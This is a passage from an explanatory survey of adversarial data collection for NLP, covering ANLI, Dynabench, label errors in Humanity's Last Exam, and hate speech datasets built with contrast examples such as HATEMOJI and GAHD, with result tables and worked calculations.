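Data from later rounds improved scores on earlier rounds' tests. Adding the second round's data raised the score on the first test by 13 points, and adding the third round's data raised the score on the second by almost 4. Some of this gain came from having more data, but when Nie and colleagues compared equal numbers of examples, RoBERTa still improved more with those from the later rounds.

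Training on earlier rounds helped the model much less against later attacks. After training on the first two rounds, BERT still did no better than chance on the third. It scored clearly above chance only after training on other examples from that round.

The tests were also harder for the model that workers had tried to fool. When both models were trained on all the data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on the first round's test, but by less than one point on the second and third, which workers wrote to fool RoBERTa. Ranking models on adversarial data is therefore somewhat unfair to the targeted model.

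To compare adversarial with standard data, the researchers replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training examples with the same number of ANLI examples. These are RoBERTa's scores on the development sets:

| Training data of equal size | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 48.0% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 93.2% | 90.8% |
| Standard and adversarial | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% |

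The adversarial examples greatly improved scores on ANLI but barely changed them on the older benchmarks. The paper reports an improvement there too, but the gain was 0.1 points on SNLI and zero on one part of MultiNLI. In a second comparison with less data, the SNLI score fell by 0.2 points.

Unlike Dinan and colleagues, the ANLI researchers had no control group writing without a model to fool. ANLI's passages are also much longer than SNLI's, which came from image captions. A model trained on ANLI sees both longer passages and adversarial sentences, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Other groups ran controlled trials from 2020 onwards.

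A smaller part of the gain may come from familiarity with the writers. Before training on ANLI, RoBERTa scored 31.1 percent on the whole test set and 31.4 percent on examples by workers who wrote only for the test set. After training, it scored 53.7 and 49.7 percent. The difference is four points out of a gain of roughly 20, though Nie and colleagues call it negligible.

### Old shortcuts and new ones

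One way to check whether the extra data made models rely less on shortcuts is to run them on "stress tests", sets of sentence pairs that other researchers had built around particular weaknesses. The table compares RoBERTa with and without ANLI in its training data.

| Stress test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
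| Many words in common | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 84.5% | 84.7% |

The large gain in numerical reasoning makes sense, given how often the workers wrote about dates and ages. But the additional training made almost no difference on negation and shared words, two of the best-known NLI shortcuts, even though the paper lists both among the tests for which ANLI was particularly useful. All the new models beat the much older system the paper used for comparison, which scored 48.8 percent on negation, but RoBERTa did so even without ANLI.

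A second check uses hypothesis-only models, which receive the worker's sentence but not the passage. If they do better than chance, the sentences themselves must contain clues to the label.

| RoBERTa model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and sentence, all training data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Sentence only, all training data | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
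| Sentence only, SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 71.8% | 62.0% |

The clues a model learns from SNLI and MultiNLI do not help on ANLI, where the model in the last row does no better than guessing. In this respect, the collection worked as Nie and colleagues intended. But a model also trained on ANLI learns new clues and scores between 43 and 50 percent without the passage.

Some of these clues may come from the attacks. If a target model treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, workers can fool it with sentences like the one about the hospital, where "not" appears in an entailment. Among the examples that fool the model, "not" then becomes evidence against contradiction, and the next model can learn this as a new shortcut.

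In the second and third rounds, the full model beat the sentence-only model by less than three points. Nie and colleagues considered whether bad training data could be the reason. RoBERTa trained only on ANLI's roughly 163,000 examples scored 86 percent on MultiNLI, about the same as BERT trained on 943,000 standard examples, including MultiNLI's own. They concluded that the training data was sound and the test sets were very difficult, but a model could still come close to the best score on those two rounds without reading the passage.

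### Dynabench: the loop as a public platform

Collecting data this way took a lot of custom software because a live model had to answer each worker within moments. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented a platform that other researchers could reuse. Many of the Dynabench researchers worked at Facebook, and several had worked on ANLI.

Annotators used Dynabench in a web browser. The attack and verification worked much as in ANLI, but annotators could see which words had most influenced the model's answer. They could also explain why a label was correct and why the model might have answered incorrectly. Organisers could open a task to volunteers or connect it to paid workers on Mechanical Turk.

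The platform started with four tasks: NLI, question answering about a passage, sentiment analysis, and hate speech detection. A fourth NLI round targeted two models with different designs so that the data would depend less on the weaknesses of one. In the sentiment task, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than those who wrote from scratch.

Kiela and colleagues report a verified error rate of 33.2 percent for NLI, across four rounds and 170,294 examples. That rate can't be right for the whole collection, because the three ANLI rounds supply all but about 1,000 of the examples and had a combined rate of 9.5 percent. It may describe only the fourth round.

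The paper also answers several objections. One is that people trying to trick a model write unnatural text. Kiela and colleagues accept this and recommend mixing adversarial and standard data for both training and testing. Another is that a model might improve on the latest round while forgetting what it learned from earlier ones, so they suggest testing on all rounds and on good fixed benchmarks. Scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, but machine translation researchers already accepted this for their yearly tests.

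An ANLI example cost about $1 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for a checked SNLI example and $0.64 for MultiNLI. The price rises as models improve, because workers need more attempts to fool them. Kiela and colleagues bet that adversarial benchmarks would last long enough to justify the cost. They also expected trained linguists to become essential for finding the remaining errors.

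*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) later let researchers upload a model to run on the platform's own servers, which also measured its speed, memory use and robustness. *Dynatask* (2022) added software for setting up new tasks.

Later work also replaced the human workers with language models. In *VAULT* (2025), one model writes sentences to fool an NLI classifier, and three others check the labels. An example is kept only if all three agree. This is much cheaper than paying workers, but the checkers may share blind spots, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a correct label than agreement among independent people.

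### ANLI in 2026

ANLI has lasted much longer than GLUE did. In 2020, GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, scored barely above chance when it received only a few examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight more recent language models on it in November 2026, without training them for the task. These are some of their results, with the ANLI scores averaged over the three rounds:

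| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 87.8% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% |

Grok 4.7 was the only model that reasoned before answering, and it answered only the first 400 items of each task. The study did not include the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the best possible score may be higher. RoBERTa and Qwen3.8-27B score nearly the same on MultiNLI but 19 points apart on ANLI, so the adversarial test still reveals differences that the standard one does not.

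The study also measured how much models depend on surface clues by deleting every noun from the test examples. Without the nouns, people often can't tell the right label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated how much of each model's lead over guessing remained. For example, a model that fell from 93 to 63 percent accuracy would keep half of its lead, since guessing gets 33 percent.

The systems that answered directly kept 36 to 72 percent of their lead on MultiNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Grok 4.7 kept 43 percent on MultiNLI and 38 percent on ANLI. The pattern also appeared in newly written examples that none of the models could have seen, so they had probably not just memorised MultiNLI. All eight language models kept more of their lead on new examples in MultiNLI's style than on those whose writers had avoided its usual clues.

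ANLI contains some clues. A word-count classifier trained on the sentences alone scored 42 to 43 percent on ANLI's three rounds, compared with 54 percent on MultiNLI. A lack of clues does not explain why ANLI is difficult, since the same language models got 93 to 98 percent of the new clue-free examples right. Long passages, arithmetic and trick wording probably account for much of the difference, and doubtful labels may too.

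### When the model is right and the label is wrong

Building a test from a model's errors selects for mislabeled examples. If an example is mislabeled and the model answers correctly, the system records a model error. A correctly labeled example enters the test only if the model gets it wrong.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with two possible labels, and 5 percent of the labels are wrong. Suppose also that the model is equally accurate on the examples with right and wrong labels. The results depend heavily on how good it is:

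| | Model 90% accurate | Model 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right label, model wrong | 95 | 19 |
| Wrong label, model right | 45 | 49 |
| Apparent model errors | 140 | 68 |
| Share that are label mistakes | 32% | 72% |

In general, if *e* is the share of wrong labels and *a* is the model's accuracy, the share of label mistakes among the apparent errors is

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

As the model improves, it makes fewer real errors but the label mistakes remain, so they make up a growing share of the examples the contest collects. If the organisers used the better model's 68 apparent errors as a test without checking them, a perfect model would score 28 percent.

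Verification helps, but it has to improve along with the model. Suppose the verifiers catch nine out of ten wrong labels and never reject a correct one. The share of surviving examples with wrong labels would then be about 5 percent with the 90 percent model and about 21 percent with the 98 percent model.

In ANLI, verifiers left 38 percent of the model's apparent errors unconfirmed in the first round, and about 51 percent in each of the next two. Not all of these cases were label mistakes, since some sentences are ambiguous and verifiers can be wrong. Writers also had a financial reason to try doubtful cases, especially as the model became harder to fool. But the rise matches what the calculation would predict for a stronger target model.

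Agreement on the retained examples was about as high as in SNLI, but removing the examples without agreement had raised that figure. The linguist flagged 3 to 4 percent of the development examples as ambiguous or debatable.

A few of the published examples passed verification with questionable labels. In one passage, a man called Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the worker wrote that he gave "some" of it. The writer and both verifiers called this a contradiction. The model predicted "entailment", which is reasonable because anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it. Another example describes *Toolbox Murders* as both 41 and 15 years old, counting the 1978 film and its 2004 remake. The label is entailment, but the ages were only right in 2019.

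The same effect occurs with pictures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a set of photographs that earlier image classifiers had struggled with. For the five most accurate models, 42 to 48 percent of the apparent errors were on images that reviewers or automated judges had flagged as mislabelled. Tests with written answers can also produce false errors when grading software rejects a correct answer because it is in a different mathematical form, as *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) points out in an audit of physics benchmarks.

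### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known recent test built around model failures is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from dozens of subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in 2025 for much the same reason that ANLI was created. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, 2026) explains that language models were scoring above 90 percent on older tests.

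In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each proposed question on several leading models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models failed. This process used two parts of the loop, an attack with feedback and a human check, but nobody retrained a model on the questions. The system recorded more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers.

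A screen like this can strongly favour wrong answers. A question whose writer gave a wrong answer nearly always passes, because the model will rarely give the same wrong answer. If 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer, they would have made up about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions, or 27 percent, before any person checked them.

The human check was not strict enough to remove them all. Reviewers did not have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question meant to be too hard for both experts and machines.

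FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, noticed strange answers in Humanity's Last Exam and checked its chemistry and biology questions against published literature. About 29 percent of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models could not answer. Phan and colleagues ran their own checks and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the answers overall and 18 percent of those in biology, chemistry and health.

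In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143, and could not settle 689. Not every question that was corrected or left unsettled had a wrong answer. Some corrections changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which does not affect a model's score, and many of the unsettled questions needed experts the team did not have.

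After the corrections, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14 to 52 percent on text questions where the team had changed the question or the answer, and from 33 to 43 percent on the full set. The other models gained about 8 to 12 points on the full set. The true effect of the corrections may be smaller, because Zhai and colleagues used language models' answers as one source of evidence when they looked for mistakes. Human experts made the final decisions, but they may have been more likely to accept corrections that matched the models' answers.

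Scale AI had already announced a "bug bounty" that offered rewards for reports of serious errors in HLE. HLE's makers also planned HLE-Rolling, a version that they would keep updating. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' guide to a widely used model ranking, now lists the original exam as a legacy test, and the ranking uses a set called HLE-Diamond instead.

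## 2020 to 2024: Hate speech rounds with paired contrast examples

Dinan and colleagues had asked only for offensive messages that the filter missed, and their filter lost precision on ordinary comments. In September 2020, Vidgen and colleagues began a collection on the Dynabench platform in which annotators could look for both hateful entries the classifier missed and harmless ones it flagged. They gathered 41,255 entries in four rounds, 54 percent of them hateful. About 15,000 of the entries are contrast examples, which are slightly edited copies with the opposite label.

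The researchers defined hate as abuse that targets people for characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Insulting one person does not count unless the insult attacks a group, and swearing at an object does not count either, so a classifier that follows this definition has to label a lot of rude text as not hateful.

### Four rounds with trained annotators

Earlier contests had mostly relied on anonymous online workers. Vidgen and colleagues instead trained 20 annotators. Ten worked for 12 weeks, and the other ten worked for only the last four. The annotators met every day and could message experts with questions while they worked. The first target model was a RoBERTa classifier trained on 468,928 texts from 11 existing datasets, and 22 percent of the texts were hateful or toxic.

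In round 1, annotators attacked the model however they liked, using its live answers to find weaknesses.

In round 2, the researchers gave annotators a list of known classifier weaknesses from earlier research. For hateful entries, the list included friendly words such as "love", rhetorical questions, and misspelled slurs. For harmless entries, it included swearing, replies that condemn hate, and words with a second meaning, as in "the black cat down the road really ruins the neighbourhood". Annotators also began writing contrast examples.

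The first version of the paper, released before the fourth round, gives success rates for some of these tactics. Harmless entries that discussed a group in neutral or positive terms fooled the model 68 percent of the time, and replies to hate did so 70 percent of the time. Harmless entries written without a specific tactic fooled it only 5 percent of the time. The model usually recognised ordinary harmless text, but naming a group was often enough to cause a false alarm.

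Round 2 also produced many near-copies. An annotator who found that "[group] are [insult]" fooled the model would enter the same sentence again with other groups. Annotators said they did this partly to cover many groups and partly to raise their success rate. But a model can learn such a template from a few copies, and the rest add little. The researchers banned templates from round 3 onwards.

They also found that some annotators had written unrealistic sentences to fit the listed weaknesses. In rounds 3 and 4, annotators therefore looked for real hateful posts online and used them as inspiration, making at least one substantial change to each. In round 4, each annotator focused on one group, looking for subtle hate and difficult harmless texts, such as neutral discussions of that group.

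### Harder texts, more disagreement

In these later rounds, several other annotators checked each original entry that fooled the model, and an expert reviewed the doubtful ones. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance), fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3. These figures count a checker as disagreeing if they accepted the label but found the entry unrealistic or disagreed about the type of hate. Without that rule, alpha was 0.93 in round 2 and 0.73 in round 3.

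The average length of an entry had grown from 73 characters to 205, and more of the hate was indirect. People disagree more about sarcastic remarks than about open insults.

Wrong labels also seem to have become more common among the apparent model errors, as one would expect with a stronger target model. According to the first version of the paper, 5,333 entries fooled the model in round 2, and the expert changed 77 labels (1.4 percent). In round 3, 1,905 entries fooled the model, and the expert changed 163 labels (up to 8.6 percent). Part of the increase comes from a stricter procedure, since one doubtful checker was enough to send an entry to the expert in round 3, while round 2 had required two.

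The next table gives each target model's macro F1 score on the development sets. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older datasets only | 41.4% | 61.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |
| Plus round 1 | 95.4% | 68.9% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Plus round 2 | 94.6% | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.4% |
| Plus round 3 | 94.9% | 85.3% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

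Training on earlier rounds helped a great deal against later attacks in the hate speech data, whereas in ANLI it had barely helped. Adding round 2 to the training data raised the score on round 3 by about 10 points, before the model had seen any round 3 examples. Adding round 3 then raised it by less than one point. The comparison with ANLI is loose because these development sets also contain contrast examples and entries that failed to fool the model, while ANLI's contain only verified model errors.

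### How to write a contrast example

A contrast example had to be realistic and clearly deserve its new label. Vidgen and colleagues also asked annotators to vary the kinds of change they made. They list several common ones, which these mild pairs illustrate:

| Change | Hateful entry | Harmless contrast example |
|---|---|---|
| Another target | Immigrants are ruining this town | The local council is ruining this town |
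| Another sentiment | It's awful having gay people round here | It's wonderful having gay people round here |
| Negation | Muslims are a threat to the UK | Muslims are not a threat to the UK |
| A comment on the hate | Women can't drive | Only a fool would say women can't drive |

Annotators also turned harmless entries into hateful ones. They wrote contrast examples without seeing the model's answers, so these examples did not have to fool it.

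A second annotator then checked each contrast example. In the first version of the paper, these checkers accepted 8,606 of 9,564 examples from round 2, or 90 percent. They thought 159 had the wrong label, and most of their other objections concerned the type of hate. An expert reviewed every example they did not accept. While trying to flip the labels of the original entries, annotators also questioned 153 of those labels, and the expert changed 32.

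A contrast example blocks a shortcut because it can keep the suspicious word while reversing the label. In the earlier hypothetical example, 90 of the 100 messages with "kill" were harmful. One of these might be "I'm going to kill you tomorrow", and its contrast example "I'm going to kill you at chess tomorrow". If annotators write a contrast example for every message and always keep the word, they add 90 harmless messages and 10 harmful ones. Then 100 of the 200 messages with "kill" are harmful, so the word alone no longer predicts the label.

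This works however skewed the original data is, but only for words that survive the change. If *p* is the harmful share of the original messages with a given word, and annotators keep that word in a share *k* of the contrast examples for both labels, the new harmful share is

(*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)) / (1 + *k*).

With *p* = 0.9, the result is 50 percent if they always keep the word, 63 percent if they keep it half the time, and still 90 percent if they never do. Replacing "immigrants" with "the local council" therefore makes "ruining" an unreliable sign of hate, but leaves "immigrants" as reliable a sign as before. Negating the sentence or praising the group keeps the group's name in both copies.

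The change itself can become a shortcut, as negation did in SNLI, which is a good reason to vary the changes.

Schneider and Goldzycher (2024), in *Building a Benchmark Dataset for Robust German Hate Speech Detection*, give a pair of sentences in which a small change in wording alters the meaning. One says that all police orders should be executed, and the other says that all police staff should be executed. "Executed" means "carried out" in the first and "killed" in the second, so a model has to use the neighbouring words to distinguish them. The second sentence calls for violence but is not hate speech under their own definition, which requires an attack on a marginalised group.

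### What an unbalanced round did to harmless text

Annotators could enter hateful or harmless texts in round 1, but 65 percent of what they entered was hateful. The published paper's error table shows that the model got 64.6 percent of the harmless entries wrong, compared with 49.2 percent of the hateful ones. The text of the paper gives these two figures the other way round. The total error rate of 54.7 percent settles which is right:

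- As in the table: 0.65 × 49.2 + 0.35 × 64.6 = 54.6 percent
- As in the text: 0.65 × 64.6 + 0.35 × 49.2 = 59.2 percent

Only the table's order gives the reported total, apart from a small rounding difference. But the first version of the paper reported errors on 74.5 percent of the hateful entries and 67.5 percent of the harmless ones, which makes it less certain that harmless entries were the easier way to fool the model. In both versions, about two thirds of the harmless entries did fool it, so the shortage of such entries was not due to a lack of false alarms to find.

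The effect appeared on HateCheck, a fixed set of 3,728 short test cases used to find which kinds of text a hate speech classifier gets wrong. Its 29 categories include threats, misspelled slurs, neutral mentions of a group, and quotations that condemn hate. After training on round 1, the model classified 91 percent of the hateful cases correctly but only 67 percent of the harmless ones. It did worse on harmless cases than the previous model, which was trained without any of the new data.

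The later rounds were split almost evenly between hateful and harmless texts. Contrast examples largely guarantee this balance, because each pair has one of each. After these rounds, both error rates on HateCheck fell, which a different threshold alone could not have achieved. The classifier wrongly flagged 7 percent of harmless cases, down from 33 percent, and missed 5 percent of hateful cases, down from 9 percent.

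It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the contrast examples, because Vidgen and colleagues introduced balance, lists of weaknesses, more realistic texts and additional annotators in the same rounds. They also changed how heavily they weighted the new data. After round 1, they trained the next model on five copies of each new training example, but after round 2 they used 100 copies. The roughly 8,000 training examples from round 2 thus became about 800,000, more than all the older data combined. They chose these numbers by testing several options on the latest development set.

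HateCheck may also have been an unusually favourable test. Two of the researchers, Vidgen and Waseem, had also worked on it, and many of its categories match the weaknesses listed for round 2. Some training examples may therefore closely resemble test cases, even if nobody copied them. The next project in the series gives reason to take this possibility seriously.

### Emoji and the sentence about the new manager

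Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) continued the collection in *HATEMOJI* with hate expressed through emoji. Someone can replace the name of a group with an animal emoji, or a violent verb with a knife emoji. A classifier trained mostly on words easily misses such messages.

The new target model was DeBERTa, another language model in the BERT family, trained on the older datasets and all four rounds of text. Ten trained annotators attacked it for three weeks in 2021, one round per week. Every entry had to contain at least one emoji. After two other people checked each entry, annotators wrote a contrast example for it by changing only an emoji or only a few words. Two people checked the contrast example as well. The final dataset has 5,912 entries, half hateful and half contrast examples. In 75 of the 2,956 pairs, most of the people who labelled the contrast example did not think its label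 had flipped.

The model error rate rose from under 30 percent in the last text round to more than 60 percent in the first emoji round. After retraining, it fell 24 points in the second round but only one more in the third. Annotators first replaced slurs and the names of groups with emoji, then turned to irony and mockery when this stopped working.

To test the models on simpler cases, Kirk and colleagues also built HatemojiCheck, a set of 3,930 short sentences modelled on HateCheck. The table shows how little the last two rounds added:

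| Model | F1, emoji rounds | F1, earlier text rounds | HatemojiCheck, hateful cases right | HatemojiCheck, harmless cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the emoji rounds | 49.0% | 84.7% | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| After the first | 76.9% | 83.7% | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| After the second | 76.2% | 84.2% | 87.6% | 84.9% |
| After the third | 75.5% | 84.4% | 89.6% | 82.0% |

About 2,000 entries from the first emoji round produced nearly all the gain, with little loss on text without emoji. The sentences in HatemojiCheck are simple, so it may not measure everything models learned from the later rounds. But the F1 score on the emoji rounds' test sets, which contain the annotators' harder entries, also stopped rising.

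The improvement was much larger for hateful cases than for harmless ones, even though the training data was balanced. Some false alarms still became rarer. When a friendly emoji replaced a violent one, making the sentence harmless, the original model marked 58 percent of these sentences as hateful. After one emoji round, the share fell to 25 percent.

The models still had trouble with neutral sentences that named a group. One set of tests uses statements such as "My new manager is a woman", with other groups in place of "woman". The model trained on the first emoji round correctly labeled 45 percent of them as not hateful, and the next model 43 percent, both below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

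The same statements become hateful when a disgusted emoji follows them, and the first retrained model classified 99 percent of these versions correctly. It would have flagged many of the sentences without the emoji too, so the score doesn't show that it understood emoji well.

The three rounds probably did not correct this mistake, because annotators had to include an emoji in every entry, which excluded neutral sentences without one. Balancing the labels does not help with a type of harmless text that is missing from the data.

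The model that failed on the sentence about the new manager scored 96 percent on HateCheck, which includes a category of neutral sentences about groups. A model can evidently score well on HateCheck and still treat a group's name as a sign of hate in a sentence it has not seen before.

### GAHD: helping annotators find other weaknesses

Annotators tend to reuse tricks that work, and writing every attack by hand is slow. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) gave annotators a different kind of help in each round after the first. The resulting German dataset, GAHD, has 10,996 entries. Seven annotators worked 30 hours each, and two more joined for the last round.

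| Round | Where the examples came from | Entries | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Annotators attacked the model freely | 2,175 | 46.0% |
| 2 | Mostly translations of English entries by Vidgen and colleagues | 4,134 | 73.6% |
| 3 | Newspaper sentences that the model flagged | 3,227 | 1.5% |
| 4 | Mostly contrast examples for difficult earlier entries | 1,460 | 39.4% |

The first round exposed gaps in the definition of hate speech. Annotators disagreed about whether French or American migrants counted as a protected group, and about texts that quoted hate without indicating the writer's attitude to it. The researchers decided to protect only migrant groups with a history of discrimination in German-speaking countries, and asked annotators to hint at the writer's attitude when quoting hate. An expert then adjusted the first-round labels to match.

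In the second round, the team machine-translated the English entries and kept those that the German model classified differently from the English label. Annotators checked whether each translation still made sense and fit its label. They also wrote 138 new entries inspired by what they read.

For the third round, the researchers ran the model on one million sentences from German newspapers. They assumed that published news contains hardly any hate speech, so nearly everything the model flagged would be a false alarm. It flagged 8,056 sentences, less than 1 percent. Annotators checked 3,227 of them, starting with those where the model was most confident, and initially marked 87 as hateful. After an expert's review, 48 were still labeled hateful.

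The other 3,179 sentences were false alarms, so the model's precision on the checked sentences was only 1.5 percent, although it flagged very little of the news overall. One false alarm, apparently from an article about football, suggested tempting "them" with the good things that would happen if they joined the better club. False alarms were easy to find in *Beat the Machine* for the same reason, which is that harmful content was rare. Goldzycher and colleagues used them as a source of training data that took little work, since annotators only had to read the sentences, not invent them.

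In the fourth round, annotators received earlier entries that the latest model got wrong or was unsure about, and tried to flip their labels. If an entry's label seemed wrong, they could say so instead. An expert checked every contrast example, and agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. (Like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.)

Training on all four rounds raised the model's macro F1 on GAHD's test set from 62 to 82 percent. The score rose by a similar amount on the German version of HateCheck but fell slightly on ordinary texts from the web. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 83 percent on GAHD when given five examples. The other language models did worse, and all of them misclassified the same 30 test entries both with and without examples. None of the 30 was hate speech, and many condemned hate or reported on hate crimes.

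### What 800 examples from each round changed

The rounds differed in size, so Goldzycher and colleagues also compared equal numbers of examples. They added 800 examples, either from a single round or from all four combined, to the original training data, then retrained the model and tested it on German HateCheck. The table shows the original model's accuracy in each category and how many percentage points each set of examples added or took away, averaged over ten training runs.

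| HateCheck category | Original | Free attack | Translations | News | Contrast | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful cases** | | | | | | |
| Strong negative emotions | 99% | −5 | +1 | −7 | −16 | −4 |
| Very negative descriptions | 99% | 0 | +1 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Dehumanising language | 98% | +1 | +2 | −1 | −4 | +2 |
| Indirect insults | 75% | −3 | +23 | −31 | −30 | +3 |
| Direct threats | 94% | −8 | +6 | −27 | −38 | −7 |
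| Threats about what "should" happen | 99% | −14 | +1 | −16 | −15 | −12 |
| Slurs | 93% | +2 | +3 | −13 | +2 | +6 |
| Hate with swearing | 97% | −6 | +3 | −6 | −7 | −2 |
| Group named in an earlier clause | 99% | −6 | +1 | −21 | −14 | −3 |
| Group named in an earlier sentence | 98% | −4 | +2 | −14 | −8 | +1 |
| Negated praise | 83% | −6 | +17 | −19 | −35 | +3 |
| Hate as a question | 98% | −13 | −2 | −21 | −21 | −26 |
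| Hate as an opinion | 99% | −6 | −1 | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Swapped letters | 96% | −9 | +4 | −19 | −16 | −13 |
| Missing letters | 91% | −3 | +7 | −9 | −6 | −1 |
| Missing spaces | 88% | −1 | +7 | −9 | −3 | +1 |
| Extra spaces | 48% | −16 | +40 | −20 | −19 | −3 |
| Numbers in place of letters | 90% | −12 | +7 | −16 | −9 | −1 |
| **Harmless cases** | | | | | | |
| Swearing | 96% | +4 | −1 | +4 | +3 | +4 |
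| Negated hate | 24% | +31 | −23 | +39 | +55 | +55 |
| Neutral mention of a group | 36% | +46 | −31 | +45 | +58 | +55 |
| Praise of a group | 24% | +29 | −23 | +34 | +57 | +55 |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | 29% | +14 | +3 | +26 | +37 | +53 |
| Condemnation that refers to hate | 37% | +37 | −4 | +36 | +40 | +44 |
| Abuse of objects | 92% | −6 | −6 | +2 | +3 | +3 |
| Abuse of individuals | 72% | +11 | +3 | +12 | +6 | +23 |
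| Abuse of other groups, such as professions | 62% | +9 | −6 | −2 | +2 | +26 |
| **All cases** | 77% | +3 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +10 |

The original model's main weakness was false positives. It correctly classified 99 percent of hateful opinions but only 24 percent of harmless sentences that praised a group.

The news sentences reduced these false alarms considerably but made the model miss more hate in every hateful category. Its detection rate for direct threats fell from 94 to 67 percent. Nearly all the added examples were harmless, and many contained words the model associated with hate, so it became less likely to flag anything. The translations, about three quarters of them hateful, mostly had the opposite effect. They improved the detection of indirect insults and oddly spaced words but made the model flag even more neutral sentences as hateful.

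The contrast examples brought the largest gain of any single round on neutral mentions of groups but, less predictably, performance on direct threats fell to 56 percent, lower than after the news round. Hateful examples made up 39 percent of the round, so a lack of them can hardly be the only reason for the drop.

The experiment separated the pairs, which likely contributed to this result. Annotators had written most of these contrast examples for entries from earlier rounds, which the model did not receive when it trained on the fourth round alone. It may have trained on the harmless version of a threat without the threat itself, and learned to associate the shared words with harmless text, the reverse of the original shortcut. The study did not train a model on complete pairs to test this explanation.

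With 800 examples in each case, mixing the rounds raised overall accuracy by 10 points, compared with 3 for the best single round. In a simple average over the categories, accuracy on harmless cases rose from 53 to 88 percent, and accuracy on hateful cases fell from 91 to 87 percent. The free attacks had a similar balance of hateful and harmless texts, but they raised accuracy on harmless cases by only 19 points and lowered it on hateful cases slightly more than the mix did. The variety of examples therefore seems to matter as well as the balance.

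The mixture did not improve every category. The score on hateful questions fell from 98 to 72 percent, the worst result for that category in the comparison. With GAHD's full training data, the score fell by only 7 points.

### Other languages since GAHD

Few projects seem to have repeated the full loop for hate speech in other languages. Most of the datasets in a recent survey, *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), consist of posts and comments that people wrote for ordinary reasons. One Swiss collection has more than 422,000 newspaper comments. For *AfriHate* (2025), Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues also labelled tweets in African languages. These texts show how people really write, but nobody chose them to expose a particular model's errors.

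Some projects have adopted parts of the method. *A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities* (2024) describes a collection in languages including Afrikaans and Ukrainian. Before they started collecting, contributors learned where the boundaries lay by training with pairs of sentences that differed only in sentiment or swearing.

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, used a language model to rewrite hateful English texts as harmless ones, producing more than 8,000 pairs. They found that the model did about as well as human writers. The pairs resemble contrast examples, but they were meant for training systems that clean up hateful text, and the model did not rewrite harmless texts as hateful ones.

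Researchers still use the older collections. *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used GAHD as its German test data, alongside Bengali and Hindi datasets. The detectors in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) include a German model trained on GAHD and the English model that Vidgen and colleagues' annotators attacked in their fourth round.

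## 2020 to 2023: Testing whether adversarial data makes better models

By 2020, several projects had found that training on adversarial data helps a model against further attacks of the same kind. It was less clear whether such data makes a model better in general. The ANLI and hate speech projects could not settle this because too much else had changed along with the attacks. To isolate the effect of the attack, researchers need an equal amount of standard data, written by similar people about the same texts, and a test that nobody wrote to fool a model.

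Three studies came closer to this. Two used reading comprehension, in which a model has to pick out the words in a passage that answer a given question.

### Three target models of increasing strength

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) examined how much the choice of target model matters. Mechanical Turk workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer. The target model then answered the question too, and the worker won if the two answers shared few words.

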